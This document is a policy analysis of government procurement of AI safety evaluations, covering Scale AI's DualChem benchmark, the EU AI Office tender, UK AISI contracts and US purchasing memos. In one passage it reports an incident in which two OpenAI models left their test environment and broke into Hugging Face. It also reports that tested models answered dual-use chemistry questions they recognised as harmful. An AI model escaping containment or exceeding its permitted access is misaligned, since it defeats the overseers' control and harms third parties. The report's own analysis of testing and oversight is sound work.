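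There is a good argument for using such a firm anyway. Scale already has experts, reviewers and software, so it can build a test more cheaply than a new company could. A government that excluded every firm that sells to AI developers might have few testers left. A government that hires Scale could still bar it from testing products in which Scale or Meta has a stake.

### Whether federal conflict rules apply

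The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government contracts, has long restricted contractors' conflicts of interest. A contractor generally may not evaluate its own products or a competitor's without safeguards, and a firm that writes the specification for a product generally may not then supply it. The definition of a conflict includes relationships with other companies, so Meta's stake in Scale AI would count. Officials can exclude a firm that has a conflict, require safeguards or waive the rule.

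But the regulation covers ordinary purchases, and most of Scale's testing work falls outside it.

| Agreement | Work | Do the conflict rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket purchase agreement, 2022 | Testing services | Yes, but Scale has no recorded orders |
| One-year contract, February 2024 | Testing framework for language models | Probably not, if it was one of Scale's prototype agreements |
| Research agreement with CAISI, February 2025 | Jointly written tests | No, because it is not a purchase |
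| Pentagon agreement, September 2025 | Data, applications and some testing | Not automatically |

The September 2025 agreement is an "other transaction", a form of contract that Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid the usual purchasing rules. The Pentagon can write its own conflict-of-interest rules into such an agreement, and NIST can do the same in a research agreement. Scale's announcements describe no such rules. If they exist, the government could publish them with little difficulty, and other agencies could then judge how far to rely on Scale's results.

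### DualChem

The research agreement produced its first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026, twenty months after the two sides signed the agreement. By then CAISI had become CAISSI. DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or harmful purposes. For example, a question about how to make a protein may come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

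Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Officials also advised on the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts then wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. This arrangement gives Scale less freedom to pick a subject that suits its customers, though Scale still controlled much of the detail.

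Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) also reports a trial in which people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a language model's help, which was still no better than the average model working alone.

The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

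An agency cannot turn these results directly into a pass mark, because a model that answers more questions correctly is more useful to chemists but potentially more dangerous, while one that refuses every question is safe but useless for this work. Officials would have to decide which answers are unacceptable, and the models' disagreement with experts suggests that an AI grader could not make that decision for them.

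Fenkell said Scale holds the data back so that models cannot learn the answers. This keeps the questions from most developers, but Scale still has them, and it sells training data to some of those developers. It is unclear whether CAISSI has its own copy of the questions or may give them to another tester. CAISSI should have a copy and the right to share it. It could also write more questions that Scale never sees. If the models of Scale's data customers did much better on Scale's questions than on CAISSI's, while other models did about equally well on both, CAISSI would have reason to suspect that test material had reached the training data.

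Fenkell said Scale could build similar tests in any subject the government wanted. Scale has also worked with other governments. It signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, according to Scale AI (2025). In November 2026 it published a test of legal reasoning with Singapore's media and technology regulator, covering 1,860 scenarios and 19 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Such partnerships spread Scale's methods, but they are evidence of a viable market only if the governments pay for the work.

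### When larger companies buy testing firms

Several firms that specialised in testing AI have been sold outright. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and built the firm's technology into a security product called AI Defense. F5, which sells software and equipment for managing network traffic, bought CalypsoAI in 2025 for $180 million and used the firm's technology in products that test AI systems and filter their inputs and outputs.

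OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI (2026) planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. Promptfoo began as an open-source project, so users can keep running and changing the code already released. They now have to decide whether to trust OpenAI to maintain a tool that looks for faults in OpenAI's models.

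The prospect of being acquired can bring firms into the market. Without public support, the hypothetical firm considering a welfare test was $3.5 million short of covering its costs. A 20% chance of selling itself for $20 million would add $4 million to its expected return, enough to cover the shortfall. Real investors make similar calculations. Promptfoo raised more than $23 million within about two years of its founding and was reportedly valued at $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

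The public benefit of an acquisition depends on the buyer. Cisco and F5 do not compete to build the most capable AI models, so their testing products can remain fairly independent of the companies that do. When a model developer buys a testing firm, the government loses an independent supplier, possibly one whose early work it paid for. A firm that is never bought may also hesitate to publish damaging results about OpenAI if it hopes OpenAI will make an offer.

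A developer can weaken a testing firm by hiring its staff, without buying the firm. In June 2026 Meta hired employees from Virtue AI, an AI security start-up that had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. Four months later Meta said it was letting them go because the arrangement had not worked out (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

Banning such sales would discourage the investment that brings new testers into the market. A government could instead require a supplier to report any large investment by an AI developer, including a non-voting one, and any departure of the staff who write its tests. The contract could then let the agency end the work and move its tests to another firm. A clause that took effect only when a developer gained majority control would not have covered Meta's stake in Scale or Meta's hiring from Virtue AI.

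## The EU AI Office's purchase of evaluations for general-purpose AI

Scale AI keeps DualChem's questions to itself, whereas the EU AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose AI, has ordered tests that are "private to the Commission". Keeping these tests secret makes it harder for AI developers to train their models on them, but it also prevents the tests' maker from selling them to anyone else.

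The AI Office ordered the tests through a tender worth about €9 million (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The tender covers general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The AI Office needs its own tests to check whether developers have done so.

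### What the contractors must deliver

Organisations could bid separately for each of the tender's six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents. The European Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* like the law, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots, though their scope varies.

Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an AI model could contribute to harm. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios, and thresholds for deciding when a risk is serious. The contractors then write new private tests and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template so different people can assess a model the same way.

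Suppose the contractor for cyber offence studies attacks on hospitals, and that 100 criminal groups try to break into a hospital each year and 1% succeed, which is one successful attack a year. The workshop sets the threshold at two successful attacks a year, so a model crosses it by raising the success rate to 2%. The contractor could then ask volunteers to attack a practice network, half of them with the model's help. If 10% succeed alone and 25% with the model, experts still have to judge how much the model would help real criminals. But they know what they are trying to estimate, whereas a buyer looking at a DualChem score has no agreed threshold to compare it with.

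The AI Office can order uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, as needed. Contractors must also brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for running complex tests of agents. The resulting harness could be the easiest product to sell elsewhere, because it stays useful after other people have seen it, but the supplier would have to compete with free harnesses such as Inspect. The AI Office could also become locked in to this supplier if the other five contractors wrote their tests to run only on its software. A common open format would avoid this lock-in.

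### The lots and their winners

The planned budgets come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works for a company that helps bidders. They total €9.08 million, which matches the figure the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave before the tender opened. In July 2025, a listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), put the estimated value at €9.33 million. The reason for the extra €250,000 is unclear.

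| Lot | Subject | Planned budget | Known contractors | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI | 2 February 2026 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear | |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, leader unclear | 2 February 2026 |
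| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others, leader unclear | 6 February 2026 |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Unclear | |

A winning bid may have been lower than the budget, and neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gives the price of its contract.

Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that bids were due on 25 August 2025 and that the Digital Europe Programme funds the tender. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) reports that its project began with a meeting in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. The Commission therefore went from an open tender to the start of work in about six months, which is quick for a public purchase.

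Three years is still a long time for a test of advanced AI to remain useful, so contractors will probably have to replace some of their tests before 2028. The notice sets no schedule for replacing them, but the AI Office can use the on-demand work and regular briefings to make some adjustments.

The notice also leaves out the award criteria. SamuelK predicted that the usual consultants would win, because they know the paperwork and most specialists in AI safety do not apply. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, and all bidders to have at least one significant earlier project they could cite. His company stood to gain from persuading more organisations to bid, although it offered its help for free.

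The two known results only partly support his prediction. Specialists in AI safety and biological threats won the first lot. Technopolis, an established consultancy, is working on the fifth. It had already helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. That experience should help Technopolis understand what the office wants, and may make it harder for newcomers to compete.

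### What the first lot pays for

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the consortium for the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp to engineer the tests. Together they will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced AI models over three years.

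If the consortium receives the full €1.8 million, it has €600,000 a year. Split equally, that is €200,000 for each of the three members, or €100,000 for each of the six organisations if the subcontractors are included. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year with overheads, the contract pays for four specialists in total.

A small evaluation team, with perhaps two biologists, two engineers, a risk modeller and a manager, would cost €900,000 a year at the same rate. Computing and studies with human participants would add €200,000, bringing the total to €1.1 million. The first lot would fund just over half of that. The lot also has to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, for which two biologists would not be enough.

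A British contract suggests that this estimate is not too high. The firm Faculty received £298,630 for four and a half months of work on threats to AI safeguards, according to *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), a contract notice from the UK's technology department (DSIT). That is about £66,000 a month, or more than €75,000, while the Commission budgeted €50,000 a month for the whole of the first lot.

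The members may have other ways to cover their costs. SecureBio will bring tests it has already built, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and has an earlier contract with the American centre CAISI. Non-profits can also use donations to pay for work that the contract does not fully cover. This would be good value for the Commission, but donors would be subsidising the EU's enforcement of its own law. A commercial firm without donors would also find it hard to bid at the same price.

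### Secret tests and saleable tools

Suppliers in a pre-commercial procurement (PCP) keep their intellectual property so that they can sell the product to others. The AI Office's notice does not settle who owns the new tests. A contractor that owned a test would gain little if it had to keep the test private to the Commission, because it could not show the test to other customers.

Suppose a contractor spends €300,000 on building and updating a private biology test, and the Commission pays it €330,000. The contractor earns €30,000, so it has good reason to accept. In the simple model of a firm's decision, the public pays the whole cost (S covers F), so the firm needs no private customers (P can be zero). When the contract ends, the firm has experienced staff and a good reputation but no product to sell, so it needs another contract to keep the staff.

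The AI Office still has good reason to want secrecy, since developers that bought the test could train their models on its questions. But keeping a test secret is hard because the tester has to put the questions to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions the first time the test is used. To prevent this, the Commission would need the developer to switch off recording, and a way to check that it had, or would have to run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor.

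Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test for mistakes, which they could do with PREFORMA's open test files. SecureBio (2026) plans quality checks and studies of how well human experts do on the same questions. These are useful, but a contractor should not be the only judge of its own work, so the AI Office could ask specialists who had no part in writing the tests to review a sample in confidence. A developer facing a fine might also demand to see the questions it had failed, so the office needs tests that can withstand expert criticism.

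SecureBio's part of the contract suggests a partial solution, since it combines existing tests with new ones made for the Commission. A firm could sell developers one version of a test for their own use and write another for the regulator. The versions must differ enough that practising on the first does not reveal what is in the second. Two versions would cost more to write than one, but they could share a risk model, software and expert reviewers.

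Several governments could also buy the same secret test. If four public institutes each paid €100,000 for the biology test, which costs €300,000 to make, the maker's profit would be €100,000 instead of €30,000, and each institute would pay less than a third of what the Commission pays alone. The maker would also depend less on one buyer. But a leak would be more likely because more people would know the questions, and the Commission would have to relax its condition that the tests are private to it. It may reasonably refuse to do so for the most dangerous subjects, but sharing seems worth the risk for tests of harmful manipulation or discrimination.

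### Who else the contractors work for

The AI Office chooses and pays the contractors, so unlike FedRAMP assessors, they do not depend on the companies they assess for this work. But a contractor could earn much more from an AI developer than from the Commission. If it received €100,000 a year from the Commission for testing models and €1 million from the developer of one of them, it would have a serious conflict of interest.

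The notice contains no conflict-of-interest terms. The AI Office should publish any such terms in the contracts, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge how far to trust the results. At a minimum, contractors should disclose their income and investments from AI developers, and should not assess a model whose developer pays them. A complete ban on outside work would be harder to justify at these prices, since few specialists could live on the contract alone.

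Developers can also influence the rules that contractors test against. The Future of Life Institute describes an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had a large part in weakening the Code of Practice. Model developers had their own workshops during the drafting, while about 350 other organisations had less access. The Commission says that everyone had equal opportunities to take part.

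A regulator has to consult the companies that know how the models work, so holding separate workshops for them does not by itself prove vendor capture. But independent testers cannot make up for weak requirements. If the Code let a developer ignore a risk, a contractor might find the danger in testing without giving the AI Office a clear breach to act on.

### How the AI Act could create lasting demand

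The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order developers to correct problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

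These powers could create two kinds of customer for evaluators. The first is the Commission, which needs evidence about each new model. If ten developers each released four important models a year and testing a model cost €20,000, the Commission would need €800,000 a year to test every model once. That is more than the annual budget of the first lot. The Commission would need less if developers had to provide the computing free of charge. The work would recur with every release, which would suit a small supplier better than a single large order.

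Developers are the other possible customers, because an outside evaluation could help them avoid a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If a €1 million evaluation reduced the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would be worth €6 million to the developer.

But the developer could spend the €1 million on more staff and test the model itself instead of hiring an independent evaluator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while only 30 allow for an independent third party. Some offer a choice between the two. Uplift studies appear only twice in the sample, in the EU's Code of Practice and in a British document. A contractor that learns to carry out such studies for the Commission may therefore find few other governments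 whose rules call for them.

The amount of testing developers buy will also depend on how much the AI Office considers enough. The office co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can give useful information about risks without being too burdensome, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). A low standard would leave evaluators with little work, while a very demanding one could favour the largest developers, which can most easily afford the tests.

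National regulators are unlikely to add much demand soon. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, warned that "most member states are almost broke" and said they were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for AI market supervision, although the deadline was August 2025.

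The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027. This could give the contractors a larger customer before their current contracts end, or it could replace them if the Commission uses the money to hire its own testers. A public institute could keep the secret test questions and run routine tests, but buy new questions from outside. This would protect the Commission's independence and still leave work for suppliers.

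### What has happened since enforcement began

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether the contractors helped to write the requests or review the answers. As of early December, neither the Commission nor the known contractors seemed to have publicly described a test of a particular model under these contracts. Some secrecy is sensible during an investigation, but the office could report how many tests it has received and how many models it has assessed without revealing any questions.

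The office may have trouble using everything it has bought. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, far fewer than the British institute has. Its staff have to attend the workshops, set the thresholds, check the tests and judge the results. Contractors can advise on these decisions but cannot take responsibility for a fine.

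An incident in July 2026 showed that the EU still depended heavily on what developers chose to disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post", according to 高, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The contractors' briefings are supposed to cover such incidents, but a contractor that relied on public sources would have depended on the same blog post. The office therefore needs its legal power to demand information as well as its contractors' expertise.

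### A small budget and a first official customer

The tender is worth about €3 million a year across six lots, or roughly 4% of the British institute's annual budget. An organisation could not hire a permanent team on its share, and one that wanted to build expensive tests would need other income.

Defenders of the tender can reply that a first official customer is worth more to a firm than the contract price. The Air Force's open SBIR awards were small too, but they apparently helped firms by showing that a large customer was interested. SecureBio describes the Commission's contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations. That record could help it win a third and reassure donors who want evidence that governments use its work.

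The comparison with the Air Force is encouraging but imperfect, because many open-award winners had a product they could sell to other customers, while the Commission's contractors have to keep their new tests private. FAR.AI is also a non-profit, so it cannot sell shares to venture capitalists. It gains mainly if other governments want similar services, or if AI developers want advice from people who know how the regulator tests.

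The second possibility is more lucrative for the contractors and more troubling. A developer would pay well to practice for the Commission's tests with the people who write them, even if those people never revealed a question. This would give the contractors a viable business, but their income would come from the companies they are supposed to help supervise. The Commission could make such work less tempting by paying contractors enough and committing early to what it will buy after 2028.

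## The United Kingdom's support for an AI assurance industry

The EU AI Office buys tests to enforce a law. The British government also buys tests, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), but it hopes private companies will pay for testing even where no law requires it. It calls this business "AI assurance", meaning services that assess and report whether an AI system can be trusted. These services include audits of how a company manages its AI as well as tests of the AI itself.

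The technology department (DSIT) set out its plans for the industry in September 2025. They mostly support the supply of assurance, through professional standards, skills and an £11 million fund for new tools. They do not oblige anyone to buy it.

### A billion-pound market, by the government's count

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the value of the goods and services it buys in. DSIT thinks the sector's gross value added could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

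In its roadmap, DSIT refers to an economic analysis but does not explain which companies were counted or how their growth was projected. The figures may come from a May 2024 assessment of the market by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which is cited in a report from Imperial College London.

The figures depend heavily on which companies are counted. DSIT also gives a much lower count of 161 UK-based assurance firms, and concedes that independent firms are a relatively small part of the market. The £1 billion may therefore include work that AI developers do on their own products, so a new testing firm can't assume that customers are ready to spend that much on independent tests.

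### Four obstacles

DSIT's first concern is quality, because buyers struggle to tell good assurance from bad. Certificates for assessors exist, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, has not accredited any of the issuers. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Firms will find it hard to charge more for careful work if buyers can't recognise it.

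Assurance firms also have trouble hiring. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law and the client's industry. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

Clients may also refuse to share training data or other confidential material with assessors. Some don't know what an assessor needs and could share too much, which creates security risks. AISI, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried out secure computing environments for evaluations, which could make sharing safer.

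The last obstacle is a lack of innovation. Independent firms often can't see how developers build new systems, so they struggle to prepare tests for them. DSIT adds that "market incentives for investment in this area are currently weak". Weak incentives are the most serious problem for a firm deciding whether to build a tool, because better courses and clearer standards won't cover its costs if too few customers want the tool.

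### Qualified assessors before certified tests

DSIT considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two.

DSIT's objections to certifying assurance methods are sound. Firms combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate would make a method harder to change while good practice was still developing. It could also suggest that experts agree when they don't. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, a security scheme in which laboratories test products, where certification takes six months to a year on average and the cost puts many firms off.

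An accreditation scheme for AI assurance firms would require common rules for very different services. UKAS is going ahead with a narrower scheme to accredit the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether a particular product gives correct answers.

Work on professional standards has been slow too. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs a consortium that launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Professional certification would come later, probably starting with auditors.

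Qualifications would help buyers who can't judge an assessor's work themselves, but they would not make the assessor independent, because the client would still choose and pay the assessor. Arthur Andersen's accountants, for example, had professional qualifications and a code of ethics when they audited Enron.

The list of required information could matter more, if developers follow it. But techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI. These companies know what they can safely share, and some would also benefit from having to share less. The consortium could reduce the risk that vendors weaken the list by publishing what assessors asked for alongside its final recommendations.

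### Where the £11 million went

DSIT planned to open the AI Assurance Innovation Fund to applicants in spring 2026. In January it signed a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice, gives a price of £10.5 million before tax. DSIT awarded the contract directly, on the grounds that no other supplier was technically suitable.

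NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million. It is unclear whether the centre's whole cost came out of the fund, which would leave only £500,000 for everyone else. In July, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the £11 million as money the fund "will issue". techUK's *One year on* (2026), which announces a meeting in late September, refers to the fund "as it opens for applications". There seem to be no public awards to assurance firms, so it is too early to say whether the fund helps them.

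The centre itself could help buyers compare AI systems. Suppose a system would correctly answer 85% of all possible questions about a welfare benefit. On a given set of a hundred questions, it could easily score between 78 and 92. A rival that scores 80 may be just as good, but a buyer who sees only the two scores will probably choose whichever system scored higher. NPL plans to work on measuring this kind of uncertainty and on making results comparable, according to its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. It also intends to help companies develop and try out assurance methods, and mentions future funding, so some of the money may still reach firms.

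The contract's targets show little about whether this works. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet both without any firm finding a customer. DSIT could also count the tools the centre helped develop that someone later paid to use.

An earlier grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, did produce tools. It gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to work on ways to detect bias in AI, in fields such as recruitment and healthcare. The results are now public, which helps users but leaves the teams less to sell. The same thing happened with the file checkers that European archives paid for.

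### What the AI Security Institute buys

AISI is part of DSIT but buys for its own needs. It also wants to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", according to Intelapp's copy of the contract notice *AI Strategic Business Partner*. The nine contracts in the table are together worth nearly £15 million, more than the assurance fund.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Procedure | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
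| Gray Swan | Measuring AI hacking ability and safeguards | £128,770 | Direct award | January 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | £293,151 | Direct award | January 2024 |
| Gray Swan | Private hacking exercises and attacks on safeguards | £440,000 | Call-off | 2024 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | Call-off | October 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | Hacking challenges for AI models | £545,000 | Call-off | December 2024 |
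| SpecOps | Simulated company networks for AI agents to attack | £999,600 | Call-off | January 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5 million | Call-off, 18 bids | July 2025 |
| Prolific | Recruiting people for studies | £5 million | Call-off, 2 bids | August 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's own risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award | October 2025 |

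A call-off is an order from a purchasing system that suppliers join in advance. The buyer can invite bids from several suppliers or choose one directly, and the notices often don't show which it did. None of the nine contracts came from an open competition advertised to every firm.

The Pentagon also approved suppliers in advance, but its agreement with 79 of them has no recorded orders. Unlike a Pentagon programme office, AISI has a budget for testing and needs the results for its own work. It also loses nothing if a test shows that another organisation's model is dangerous.

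AISI can also buy quickly. Bids for the simulated networks closed on 20 December 2024, and the contract ran from 13 March to 30 April 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The time from the bid deadline to the end of the contract was a little over four months, which is fast enough for tests that may be out of date within a year.

The largest testing contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). Quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%. Suppliers will evidently come forward when a government has money to spend, but the 17 losing bidders needed other customers. The winner, Rethink Priorities, already had the £545,000 contract listed by DSIT. Gray Swan's second contract also built on existing work (DSIT, 2024). Repeat contracts make good use of a supplier's experience but can leave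 it dependent on AISI.

Prolific's contract shows how expensive some evaluations are. It covers about 20 studies of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, each with around 200 participants for four hours, and another 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. DSIT received only two bids for this work, perhaps because few companies can recruit so many participants.

These contracts do less for a specifically British industry. The notices list Gray Swan in Pittsburgh, SpecOps in Seattle and SaferAI in Paris. AISI probably gets better tests by buying abroad, and a rule that favoured British firms would have excluded some of the few specialists available.

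As with the EU's private tests, suppliers may also be left with no product to sell to other customers. Gray Swan's exercises were to be "non-public", and SpecOps had to avoid trying its tasks on any model that kept a record of them. The notices don't settle who owns the finished tests.

According to DSIT, AISI also paid SaferAI to examine AISI's own methods. Few buyers in this field have commissioned such a review. But AISI both chose and paid the reviewer. If AISI published the review, outsiders could judge how critical SaferAI had been.

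### What free software does to the market

SpecOps had to make its networks work with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This protects AISI from lock-in, because another firm can run or extend the networks without buying SpecOps' software. It also gives evaluators a reason to learn Inspect, which they can then use for other clients.

In the welfare test example, building and updating the test cost $6 million over three years. Suppose the harness accounts for $1 million of the building cost and $250,000 of each year's updates. If the firm uses Inspect instead of its own harness, the total falls to $4.25 million. The firm expects a margin of only $2.5 million from its customers, so it still stays out of the market. But if a research contract covers the remaining $2 million of building costs, the contract and the margin together bring in $4.5 million, and the firm enters. Without Inspect,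 the firm stayed out even with a $3 million contract.

Free software offers rivals the same saving, which makes it cheaper for them to enter the market, but it doesn't create more customers. If a second firm entered and took half the customers, each would have $3.25 million and neither would cover its costs.

Firms that sell evaluation harnesses have to offer something Inspect lacks, such as support or reports that a manager can understand. Selling harnesses can still be a good business, since Promptfoo attracted investors with an open-source tool before OpenAI agreed to buy the company.

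### Could the government promise to buy a test?

The closest British example of an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product once it is developed, is for computer chips. In November 2025 the government said it would spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI hardware if start-ups developed chips that could run AI models to a set performance standard. The companies bear the risk of failure but know they have a buyer if they succeed.

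Chips suit this method because a buyer can measure their speed and energy use on agreed tasks. A specification for an evaluation tool would need to cover much more. The SpecOps contract is a good start, since it called for the tasks, an automatic grader, a working solution to every task and an estimate of the human expertise required. Without the solutions, a supplier could make a test look difficult by including tasks that nobody can solve. In its grant competition *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, the UK government also asks for a harness that other people can use and details of the licence.

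The government would then need a way to decide whether the tool works. For the welfare test, it could require the tool to find 90% of the errors planted in a set of systems, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of correct decisions. The supplier must not see those systems in advance or run the trial itself. NPL's centre would be an obvious candidate to run it.

Because AI tests go out of date so quickly, the government would also have to set their difficulty relative to the best models available at delivery and pay for regular replacements. But a supplier can't know how good those models will be, and if it thinks the target is too uncertain, the promise won't bring it into the market. In the earlier example, a promised margin of $6 million brought the firm in because it saw an 80% chance of meeting the specification. It would have stayed out if it had put the chance below 75%.

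Even a detailed specification can't ensure that a test of dangerous abilities shows what a model could do in practice. SpecOps can prove that its tasks are solvable, but not that a model that solves them could break into a real company. The government could reasonably promise to buy tests with known right answers, such as the welfare test. For tests of hacking or weapons, short contracts like AISI's are safer because officials can change the work as they learn more.

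### Whether anyone has to buy assurance

Supporters of the government's approach believe demand is already growing. techUK reports that investors want evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and its members include firms that would benefit from a larger market. Still, the claim is plausible for banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a faulty system.

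Critics can point out that companies have no obligation to have their AI assessed. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by the blogger wildandempty, notes that the roadmap tries to shape the market without discussing product regulation. DSIT also left the certification of AI products out of scope. Better-trained assessors are more useful to companies that already want an assessment, but they give other companies little reason to get one.

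Public bodies could provide the missing demand, but the government has not announced a general requirement for them to do so. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked about independent testing requirements for AI in public procurement. In a written answer in June, the minister cited security standards, contract terms and independent checks of the government's most critical systems. On assurance of specific products, the minister said only that the government was "considering" how to support it. In March a minister had answered a February question about help for AI safety and assurance start-ups by citing up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, according to UK Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026). That money can help firms start and grow, but it doesn't give them customers for their tests.

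The government has since launched a £100 million scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies for public services (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The government could require the resulting products to pass an independent test before any hospital or council uses them. If it set aside 2% of the money for testing, evaluators would have £2 million of work, and the companies they tested would neither choose nor pay them.

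## US civilian rules for buying AI in 2026

Under a rule in place since autumn 2025, US civilian agencies must test the AI they are offered, as far as practicable, before they buy it. They can run the tests themselves and can sometimes let the seller do it, so they can follow the rule without hiring an independent evaluator. The British government has not announced a general rule that public bodies must have AI tested before they buy it.

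### The 2025 purchasing memos

The White House budget office issued two memos on AI on 3 April 2025, one on how agencies use it and one on how they buy it (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*). The purchasing memo applies to contracts for which agencies have requested bids since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts they have extended since then. It does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies or common products that happen to contain some AI, such as word processors.

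*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing a supplier. The contract must then let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three months. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined. The data should closely resemble real cases, and the seller should not have access to them.

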